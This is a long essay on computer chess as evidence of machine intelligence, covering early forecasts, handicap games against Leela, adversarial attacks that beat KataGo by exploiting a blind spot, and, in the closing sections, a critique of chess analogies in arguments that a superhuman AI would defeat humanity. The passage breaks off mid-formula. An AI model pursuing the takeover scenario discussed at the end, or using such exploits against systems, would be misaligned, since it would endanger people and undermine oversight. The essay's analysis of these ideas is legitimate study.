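Simon told a meeting in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He also forecast that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. He and Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In October 1960 NSS, the chess program they wrote with Shaw, lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes all four forecasts and reports that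 a Soviet researcher found the one about chess "conservative".

In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Donald Michie took the bet, as did John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy was still optimistic two decades later, when he suggested in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that a program might beat the world champion in 1992.

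| Forecast | Made | Expected by | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion |
| A program beats Levy in a match | 1968 | 1978 | 1989 |
| A program beats the world champion | 1989 | 1992 | 1997 |

The optimists were right about what would happen, but it took two to four times as long as they expected. In an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is generous to the chess forecast, which was wrong by nearly thirty years.

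Deep Blue's method was a bigger problem for Simon's view than the delay. Dr. Dobb's describes NSS as the first program meant to imitate how grandmasters play. Its programmers estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Simon hoped to discover the rules of thumb that make this possible. Deep Blue won by calculating far more than any person can, so although the forecast came true, researchers learned little from it about how people choose their moves.

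### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

Dreyfus took the slow progress of the early programs as a sign that they were missing something. He divided a chess player's thinking into "counting out," which means working through possible moves one by one, and "zeroing in," which means noticing which part of the board is worth that effort.

Dreyfus's example was a player whose spoken thoughts Newell and Simon had published. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then counted out a line in which a pawn move drove back a bishop and a queen check won the rook. Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. In his view, cues from all over the board had made that area look promising while staying at the edge of the player's awareness, which he called the fringe of consciousness. Similarly, the front of a familiar house looks thicker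 than a mere façade because one is dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

Newell and Simon could answer that the player had counted out unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious counting was fast and accurate, the player then switched to counting slowly and consciously instead of waiting for the best move to occur to him. He concluded that digital computers could only count out, and that significant progress in chess and similar fields would require a completely different kind of machine. He compared calling the existing programs progress to climbing a tree and claiming to be nearer the moon.

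Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged the game that Dreyfus lost to Greenblatt's program, then replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert reports that a newsletter printed the game under Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

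Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, he argued, Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers had just failed, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere. If it didn't, because it wasn't world champion or didn't think like a person, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would surpass the best people or think like them. Researchers could accept that and still expect machines to reach ordinary human competence. Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a million times larger could do.

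Dreyfus was largely right about people, since much of a master's skill lies in choosing which moves to examine. He was wrong about digital computers in two ways. Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world champion by counting out, if it did enough of it. AlphaZero's policy network, running on digital chips, then did something close to zeroing in by picking out promising moves before any search began. Its chess results don't show whether the network has anything like a fringe of consciousness.

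### Hofstadter's revision and the moving standard

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

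Supporters of artificial intelligence often complain that critics treat a task as proof of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then call it mere calculation. Hofstadter did narrow his idea of thinking, as Shannon had foreseen people might.

The charge is fair when a critic never says what result would change their mind. Papert's dilemma shows that Dreyfus was vulnerable to it, because he declared progress near its limit without saying what would lie beyond that limit. The charge is less fair to Hofstadter, who had said in advance what a champion program would be like. Deep Blue had the strength he described without the general intelligence, and that evidence led him to give up his belief that playing chess so well required general intelligence.

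Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, points out in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that Deep Blue played chess better than any person but could do nothing else, and couldn't even move the pieces on a physical board. He thinks people overrate such machines because they compare them with human champions, who are usually capable in other ways too. He expected artificial intelligence to remain a collection of narrow systems for the foreseeable future. Language models, which can write programs, translate and play some chess, have since made that forecast look wrong, but his point about Deep Blue doesn't depend on the forecast.

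### Racing fruit flies

Chess could be useful to science even if playing it well didn't require general intelligence. In the mid-1960s the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the computer time he spent on chess at a physics institute in Moscow. He called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy, whose group at Stanford played Kronrod's institute by telegraph, popularized the phrase. Simon and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, made a similar comparison for psychology. They thought the field needed standard tasks around which knowledge could accumulate.

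Geneticists study fruit flies to learn about heredity in general. McCarthy imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that elephants were more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks and cost little to feed, and that thousands fit in a bottle. By this standard, chess research succeeds if it teaches something that applies beyond chess.

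McCarthy thought computer chess had mostly failed as research into intelligence. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's 1997 victory, he wrote that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, but mainly they would have very fast flies. In 1989 he had complained that neither the sportsmen, who wanted to win tournaments, nor the manufacturers, who wanted to sell chess computers, had much reason to publish how their programs worked.

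He named three human methods that harder problems would require and that tournament programs had dropped or never had:

- People consider only the promising moves, as early type B programs tried to do before programmers went back to examining every move.
- People carry conclusions from one position to another. An early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar one had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed to rescue it. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times each.
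- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before but programs could no longer search deeply.

An endgame from Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis shows what he thought was missing. White can win by walking the king around a group of blocked pawns and capturing the black pawn on e6. Black's king can't interfere, because it has to stay on the eight squares from which it can stop a white pawn from promoting. A person sees that it doesn't matter which of these squares the black king visits, so one plan covers thousands of move sequences. If White's king started further away, the walk would take 14 moves instead of 10 but would be no harder to plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked the entrants at a computer championship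 to try the position. Every program solved it within 20 seconds, but by searching the individual sequences.

Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy and explains why programmers kept choosing search. Minimax was easy to write, hard to break and played better on every new computer, so its users could show steady progress when most of the field could not. He compares this with genetics, where choosing the fruit fly favoured the study of inheritance over that of embryos. He judges that computer chess produced little fundamental theory.

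McCarthy's remedy was to allow only programs with severe computing limits, such as one second per move on a standard machine. Pocket Fritz 4 later confirmed his belief that champion-level play needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. But engines achieved this efficiency without his rules. Competition helped, since Stockfish's programmers brought back selective search because it won games.

He also overestimated what other games would require. He wrote that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go, and that programs were weak because they couldn't do it. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Nobody had programmed it to divide the board, although its networks may have learned to do something similar.

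Kasparov argued in an editorial on AlphaZero that chess still serves as "a laboratory of cognition". Research on AlphaZero's concepts and on look-ahead inside Leela's network supports his view, because it uses chess to develop methods for finding out what a neural network computes. This is close to the use McCarthy wanted, though it began only after engines had become far stronger than human players.

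### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave a more general reason why a chess result is weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separated skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Programmers can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks.

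Deep Blue's team gave it skill by building in chess knowledge by hand, while Stockfish's developers did so by supplying training data. A person who looked at a new position every second, day and night, for eighty years would see about 2.5 billion, a small fraction of the number used to train Stockfish's latest network. By Chollet's definition, a beginner who becomes a decent player after a few hundred games may show more intelligence than Stockfish.

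AlphaZero partly answers this objection because its learning method was not specific to chess, although each game needed its own network and an enormous number of practice games. Another reply is that how efficiently a player learned makes no difference to the opponent. Kasparov learned chess from far less experience than Deep Blue's builders put into their machine, and he still lost. Chollet's measure is a better guide to how a system would handle an unfamiliar task, but skill decides a contest at a task the system already knows.

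### Engines and language models as test cases

Chess engines are the clearest evidence that strength at chess does not indicate general ability. They have the highest ratings of any players but no ability outside the game. This refutes the claim that a successful chess machine must have reached the core of thought.

Chess may still be informative about systems that can also do many other things. Language models are a better test of this. Google and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of each other in November 2025, each as its company's most capable model. Their Game Arena ratings were 1,089 points apart, which by Elo's formula means the Claude model would be expected to score about one point in 500 games against Gemini. They were much closer than that as general assistants. On ChessBenchLLM, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is rated more than 1,200 points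 above GPT-5.5, from 2026.

Some of this spread probably comes from how the tests are set up. But a score that depends so heavily on retry rules or the effort setting still can't be a reliable measure of general ability.

Special training on chess further separates chess skill from general reasoning, as it did for QUEEN. AI companies generally don't say how much chess their models trained on. A high rating could therefore reflect good reasoning, a large amount of chess in the training data, or both.

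### What chess can still measure

Epoch AI maintains its chess puzzles although it thinks chess has little broader significance. It thinks the puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning, and calls them a "lite" version of more elaborate tests that use video games.

Chess is best at testing exact calculation. One overlooked reply can ruin a long line of otherwise good moves, and an engine can find the mistake without anyone judging how convincing the explanation sounds. Chess also tests whether a model can keep track of a situation that changes with every move. This affects how well the model plays as well as whether its moves are legal, as QUEEN's poor results without its training on the board showed.

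Chess results are most informative when only one thing changes. If the same model plays much better with more time to reason, under the same rules and against the same opponents, the extra reasoning is probably responsible. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Auditors of Epoch AI's chess puzzles found that the limit on a model's output and the model used to grade answers had varied even within a single recorded version of the test. Epoch AI has since published a log of changes, but it can't establish which version of Stockfish chose the correct moves.

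Even a perfectly run chess test leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. The rules specify the goal, the legal moves and everything relevant to the decision, so the player never has to work out what is worth achieving or which facts matter. A rating also doesn't measure how quickly a system could learn something else. Testing a system on chess with slightly different rules, as Cruz suggested for chess networks, would come closer to measuring this.

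## Handicap games and other ways a weaker player beats a stronger one

Handicap games measure the lead of top engines over people more directly than even games or ratings do. People no longer win even games against these engines, so the results can't show how large the lead is, and ratings are hard to compare because people and engines belong to separate pools. In a handicap game, the engine starts with one or more pieces missing, and its lead is measured by the handicap at which the person scores half the points.

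A person who starts far enough ahead would win every game by playing correctly. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Graham Laight points out that the engine can therefore win, or even draw, only if its opponent makes a mistake. The results depend on how often people make such mistakes and how well the engine provokes them.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of games in 2023 against Stockfish 14 at Lichess's strongest level. The blogger's Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in slower games, which an online calculator converted to a FIDE rating of about 1100. The blogger wanted to question the claim that people could not expect to win a conflict with a more intelligent AI, whatever their resources.

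| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's wins | Stockfish's rating on titotal's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 90% | about 720 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | about 1100 |
| Rook | about 50 | about 2% | about 1750 |

The last column applies Elo's formula to titotal's results and FIDE rating, which avoids comparing ratings from different pools. The samples are small, so nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from about 60% to 98%, and two wins in four with a rate from 15% to 85%. titotal also played a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

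At queen odds, titotal avoided serious blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. On Shannon's scale, titotal starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left for setting traps.

Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, although the handicaps differ by only one point on that scale. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, so at first the game was almost equal. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

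A handicap is also worth less to weak players than to strong ones. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, who put a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master. He estimated that a player rated 2400 can start without a knight against one rated 1800 and score about half, as can an 1800 against a 1400, a 1400 against an 1100, and an 1100 against a 900. The knight's value falls from 600 points to 200 across these pairings, and Kaufman put it at perhaps 50 for eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident.

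### Why an ordinary engine handles a handicap badly

One objection to titotal's experiment is that nobody had trained Stockfish to play from a queen down. Its network learned from ordinary positions, and its search assumes that the opponent will make no mistakes. Either could make it play a handicap game badly.

When Leela Chess Zero's developers tried out its ordinary networks with pieces missing, the quality of play fell quickly as the handicap grew, according to *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network seemed to "hallucinate" them back onto the board, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

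The second problem comes from minimax. In a lost position every move loses against perfect replies, so the search picks the move that loses least, even if another would give a human opponent a real chance to go wrong. In the discussion of Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Uri Blass gave an example from a game by Kaissa, a Soviet program of the 1970s. Black is to move, and lowercase letters are Black's pieces.

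```
8  Q  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7  .  .  .  .  r  p  .  p
6  .  p  .  q  .  b  p  .
5  .  B  .  n  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  P  p  .  P  .
3  .  .  .  .  B  .  .  P
2  P  P  .  .  .  P  .  .
1  .  .  R  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White's queen is giving check from a8. If Black blocks with the rook on e8, White takes it. If the king goes to g7, White can force mate in five moves, but only by first sacrificing the queen on f8. Kaissa gave up the rook, and according to Blass today's ordinary engines do the same. Kaufman argued in the same thread that the king move is better in practice. Losing a rook for nothing amounts to resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the queen sacrifice without a hint.

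### A search that expects mistakes

Leela's odds bots on Lichess address both problems. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first bot, for knight odds, which began accepting challenges in November 2023. It used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as the weaker player, so it avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated.

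About a year later, volunteers began training networks specifically for odds games, and these were much stronger, Kaufman recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They trained the networks on knight-odds games between the contempt version and an engine that imitates strong human players, as Marcogio9 explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024). The new network could therefore learn which positions such an opponent tends to misplay.

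The next improvement was to the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that more search improved the earlier bots' play only up to a point, about 800 positions per move at queen odds, and then made it worse. As Monte Carlo tree search runs longer, it spends a growing share of its visits on the opponent's best reply. Its evaluations increasingly reflect an opponent who finds that reply, so the program goes back to playing like an ordinary engine.

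Joshi's version searches the opponent's turns normally for a fixed number of visits to each. After that, it chooses the opponent's replies at random in the proportions reached by then, and doesn't adjust them however good or bad the replies turn out to be. On the program's own turns, the search continues as usual.

Suppose Leela is evaluating a move that sets a trap. The opponent's natural capture would leave Leela with a value of +0.6, and a hidden defence would leave it with −0.9. When the visit proportions freeze, the search has given eight visits to the capture and two to the defence. The trap is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.30, so Leela chooses it over a solid move worth −0.8. An ordinary search would continue until nearly all its visits went to the defence, value the trap at almost −0.9, and choose the solid move.

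Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Examining 25 times as many positions made the ordinary search worse, because it gave more weight to replies this opponent was unlikely to find. The same increase helped once the search allowed for mistakes. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 rating points to the bots' results against people online.

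Playing for mistakes is risky. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random. A player who tries to exploit an opponent's habits gives up that protection. Similarly, a trap usually leaves Leela worse off if the opponent avoids it.

But not everything the bots do depends on tricking people. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal applies the same reasoning to the side with more material.

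### Fast games against grandmasters

Most of the results below come from Kaufman, who runs the bots on his own computers, chooses their networks and tunes their settings. The games are public on Lichess, and other people have reported some of the scores independently. A time limit of 5+3 gives each player five minutes for the game plus three seconds per move.

| Date | Player | Odds | Time limit | Score (human first) |
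|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, then 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5 at first | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

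Navara played the contempt version, before the special networks existed. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who commentated on the match, describes it in *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024). Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games. He planned to keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time limit to give Leela more of a chance. Both of his losses came after that. In one of them, according to Sadler, his advantage on the board hadn't shrunk when he started to run out of time.

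The special networks changed the results. In three earlier matches against grandmasters at knight odds with a 15+10 time limit, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. Against Lenderman at the same odds and time limit, Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, though the match was unofficial. The first player to win six games would win Liang's match. The final score comes from the VnExpress newspaper article *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

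Nakamura had planned to play only three games at knight odds. He won the first, lost the next two and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but did not get one. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) confirms the score and says he was then ranked second in the world. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought Nakamura had done well. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version and won none. At rook odds Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he had expected the larger handicap to help him more. A match at queen odds, played even faster, ended in a tie.

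In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore the queen-for-knight bot over 30 consecutive games. The bot starts without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games, played at three minutes or the equivalent. Kaufman then added a second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit, and several grandmasters failed to win the prize. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won it after a losing first day. Felix Xie, an international master, had the next best score, 25–32.

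Beating Leela in this challenge took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move made a big difference. People often failed to win endgames in which they were still about a piece ahead.

Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess engines since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz results prove little, because people make simple oversights when they play fast. He asked for games of 30 or 60 minutes. Kaufman answered that cheating is harder to detect in long games, and that few titled players would play them for small prizes. But he agreed that the time limit matters, and expected a bot to perform several hundred points lower in long games. He also conceded that at full queen odds the person usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

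### Classical games

In classical chess each player has an hour or more. The bots have still moved at about the speed of fast chess, so the longer time limit has mainly benefited their human opponents.

In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, who was 60, rated 2473 and had helped to prepare Deep Blue, played eight games against Leela at knight odds, with 60 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Benjamin won 4½–3½, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Leela took about a second per move in the first three games and lost two of them. Kaufman then raised its search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew the rest. He admitted that the improvement could be a coincidence.

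The largest classical test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem and played the bots online, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played 31 games at rook odds, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gave Leela a performance rating of 2321, above the 2300 rating that FIDE requires for its third-highest title, FIDE Master. Leela ran on a home computer that played up to 12 games at once.

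Two features of the event complicate that figure:

- Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so Leela's true performance may have been higher.
- Leela is tuned for opponents strong enough to score half at the given odds, and it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accepted these draws and stronger ones played on. This may be why Leela's performance was higher, at 2417, in its 17 games against titled players.

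No player beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it with Stockfish, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close. In a few games at other odds, Leela beat the strongest player, an international master rated 2463, at knight odds, and scored one win, three draws and one loss when it started without either of its knights.

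Kaufman estimated from these results that a classical match at rook odds would be even against an opponent rated about 2400, and one at knight odds against an opponent rated about 2600. He also revised the values of the missing pieces, putting a knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 at the start of a game. He thinks the traditional values suit endgames better. The rook's value of only 4 pawns helps to explain why titotal had trouble at rook odds.

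In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the same bot had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Kaufman attributes the difference to the time limit. Some of it may instead be due to underrated juniors in Jerusalem, who would have lowered the bot's result there.

### An estimate for a missing queen

An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, tried to calculate how much weaker an engine plays without its queen. It assumed that AlphaZero is rated 3500 and that a pawn is worth 200 rating points, and concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, which amounts to counting the queen as ten pawns. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it reliably.

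This arithmetic subtracts points from an engine rating and treats the result as a human one. It also assumes that a pawn is always worth the same number of points, although Kaufman's figures for a knight range from about 50 to about 1,000 depending on the players. The Leela Chess Zero project compared its bot's results at different odds and found that a pawn's worth of material changed the performance by about 70 points. At that rate, a queen would be worth about 630.

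Engines playing without a queen have performed both below and above a rating of 1500. Stockfish performed at about 720 against titotal. Leela's queen-odds bot performed at 2000 to 2700 in 2024, depending on the time limit, and by December 2025 a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master to score half against it in blitz. In bullet games (one minute per side) against people with Lichess bullet ratings over 3000, it won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

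Time limits may explain some of the difference between the two engines, but most of it probably comes from Leela's training and search, since Stockfish is at least as strong in ordinary chess. The post's figure of 1500 is therefore too low for an engine built to give odds. The post's prediction about the grandmaster still looks right for long games. If the bot plays several hundred points worse in them than in blitz, as Kaufman expects, its rating would be about 2000, far below 2500.

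### Closed positions

People can also do well against a stronger engine by steering the game into positions it evaluates poorly. VnExpress reports that Benjamin won his first two games with closed, symmetrical pawn structures, which engines have long handled badly. When the pawns block each other, the search finds few captures or threats, and a plan for breaking through may take dozens of quiet moves. Benjamin didn't reach such a structure in his next two games, and both were draws. These four games are a small sample, and Leela was searching less in the early games than in the later ones.

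Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who has played thousands of games against the bots, used this method to draw a game that he posted in the discussion of *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He started a rook ahead and closed the position with a chain of pawns. From move 23 to move 125 he did little except move his king back and forth between two squares, while Leela moved its pieces around behind its own pawns but could not break through. In 14 games at rook odds, Restrepo drew five and lost nine, for a score of 2½. Nakamura, a far stronger player, had scored 4½ at the same odds and time limit.

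But closed positions make it harder for either side to win. Restrepo drew games he had started with a winning advantage. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela often played for a closed position, because its opponents then had trouble seeing how to win without giving some material back.

### Beating Go programs without a handicap

In Go, weaker players have beaten superhuman programs from an even start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker played repeatedly against an unchanging copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best ones. Joshi's search for Leela uses a similar idea.

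The attacker doesn't play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting one error. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. Human experts learned the method and beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

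These rings probably arise too rarely when a program plays against itself for its network to learn to judge them. Joshi suggests that training with the new search could make programs more robust, because the search looks for positions the network evaluates badly. Joshi hasn't tested this against such attacks.

Wang and colleagues could still exploit the weakness in versions of KataGo trained to defend against it. In 2024 a team that included several of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-built examples of the problem, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different type. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

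## From superhuman chess to decisive advantage over people

People can beat a machine that plays far better than they do if they start far enough ahead or find a weakness it doesn't account for. Many writers on AI nevertheless use chess to argue that people would lose a conflict with a more capable machine. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that people would lose to a generally more competent AI just as they would lose a chess game to Stockfish. They say nobody can predict exactly how, because that would take as much skill as the AI has. In their view, the AI would not care about people but would want the resources people need, and humanity would go extinct.

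The argument rests on three premises:

- One can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting its moves.
- An AI could be as far above people in general as an engine is above an amateur at chess.
- A conflict between people and an AI would be enough like a game for skill to decide it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky defended the first premise in an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He believes that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, but he would guess the same next move for both, since he can only look for the best move himself. The belief only leads him to give more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that they will arrive. Robert Miles,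 who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the point with an amateur playing a grandmaster.

The article *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer estimates the probability that it will play each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer is equally unsure of the next move in both cases, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

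Suppose that each turn the observer gives a 2% chance to moves that seem to lose a piece, in case Deep Blue's search has found a reason to play one. RandomBlue will then play at least one such move in 55% of its 40-move games (1 − 0.98^40), usually losing the piece without compensation. Deep Blue will play one only if its search has found a good reason. A surprising move therefore makes the observer more confident of beating RandomBlue and less confident of beating Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by copying them.

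These predictions depend on knowledge that people may not have about a future AI. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city. In chess, the rules set the goal, and people can judge an engine's strength from thousands of games. An AI that nobody has built has no such record, and its goals are uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the uncertainty about goals by arguing that the AI would want resources whatever its goals were. Wanting resources would make a conflict with people more likely, but it doesn't show who would win.

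There must also be a way to win. Stockfish with only a king left can't beat a beginner, however unpredictable its moves are, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Yudkowsky (2015) makes a similar point in *Cognitive uncontainability* about noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes one way an AI might cause human extinction. According to its *Resources for Part II*, the story isn't a prediction, because a few uncertain choices are enough to make any particular path unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The ending could still be likely if most other paths led to it too.

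People lose to chess engines in many different ways, which confirms that most paths in chess end the same way. Whether this also holds for a conflict with an AI depends on the other two premises. The first premise is therefore sound, but it only explains why a critic can't refute the argument by asking for the exact moves.

### How far above people an AI could be

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) divides the second premise into two questions: how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily it could reach that level.

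Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of people who doubt that there is much room above human intelligence. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, believes that anyone who has learned the main ideas of chess is in the top tier, where no player is truly better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, who beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay. Humman blames bad luck because he didn't see the loss coming until his last rook fell. He then uses the same reasoning to dismiss the idea of superhuman intelligence.

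A young woman named Tessa replies that if differences in strengths and weaknesses made it meaningless to call one mind better than another, as he argues, people would be no smarter than squirrels. She adds that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts, while a machine could fill a building.

Tessa's reply refutes the claim that minds can't be compared, but it doesn't show how much a better mind could achieve. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress can hit bottlenecks. They deny only that the limits must lie close to human ability.

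Comments on titotal's post about odds games describe two possibilities. In one, people handle real life about as well as a four-year-old plays a third game of chess, still forgetting half the rules. In the other, chess has a level beyond which players nearly always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. Chess may fit both descriptions, since extra skill helps a lot against amateurs but much less between two top engines playing from an even position. Nobody has measured where people stand on a comparable scale for politics, business or war, but their frequent and serious mistakes suggest that they are well below the top.

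An AI's abilities might also be uneven. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives positions in which Stockfish has a large material advantage but can't make progress. Stockfish fails to recognize this even though beginners can, yet it still beats everyone. The post concludes that an AI could prevail without being better than people at every task.

The attacks on the Go program KataGo show that a single weakness can be enough to lose. A weakness matters if the opponent can find it and steer the contest towards it. Against Stockfish, people rarely survive long enough to do so. The attackers could practise against KataGo as much as they needed, but people could do the same against an AI only if they could test it safely beforehand.

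The second question, how easily an AI could pull far ahead, often turns on whether AI systems could design better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion of intelligence. A post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, objects that designing machines may bring diminishing returns, as searching does in chess. If intelligence I grows at a rate

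dI/dt = k log I,

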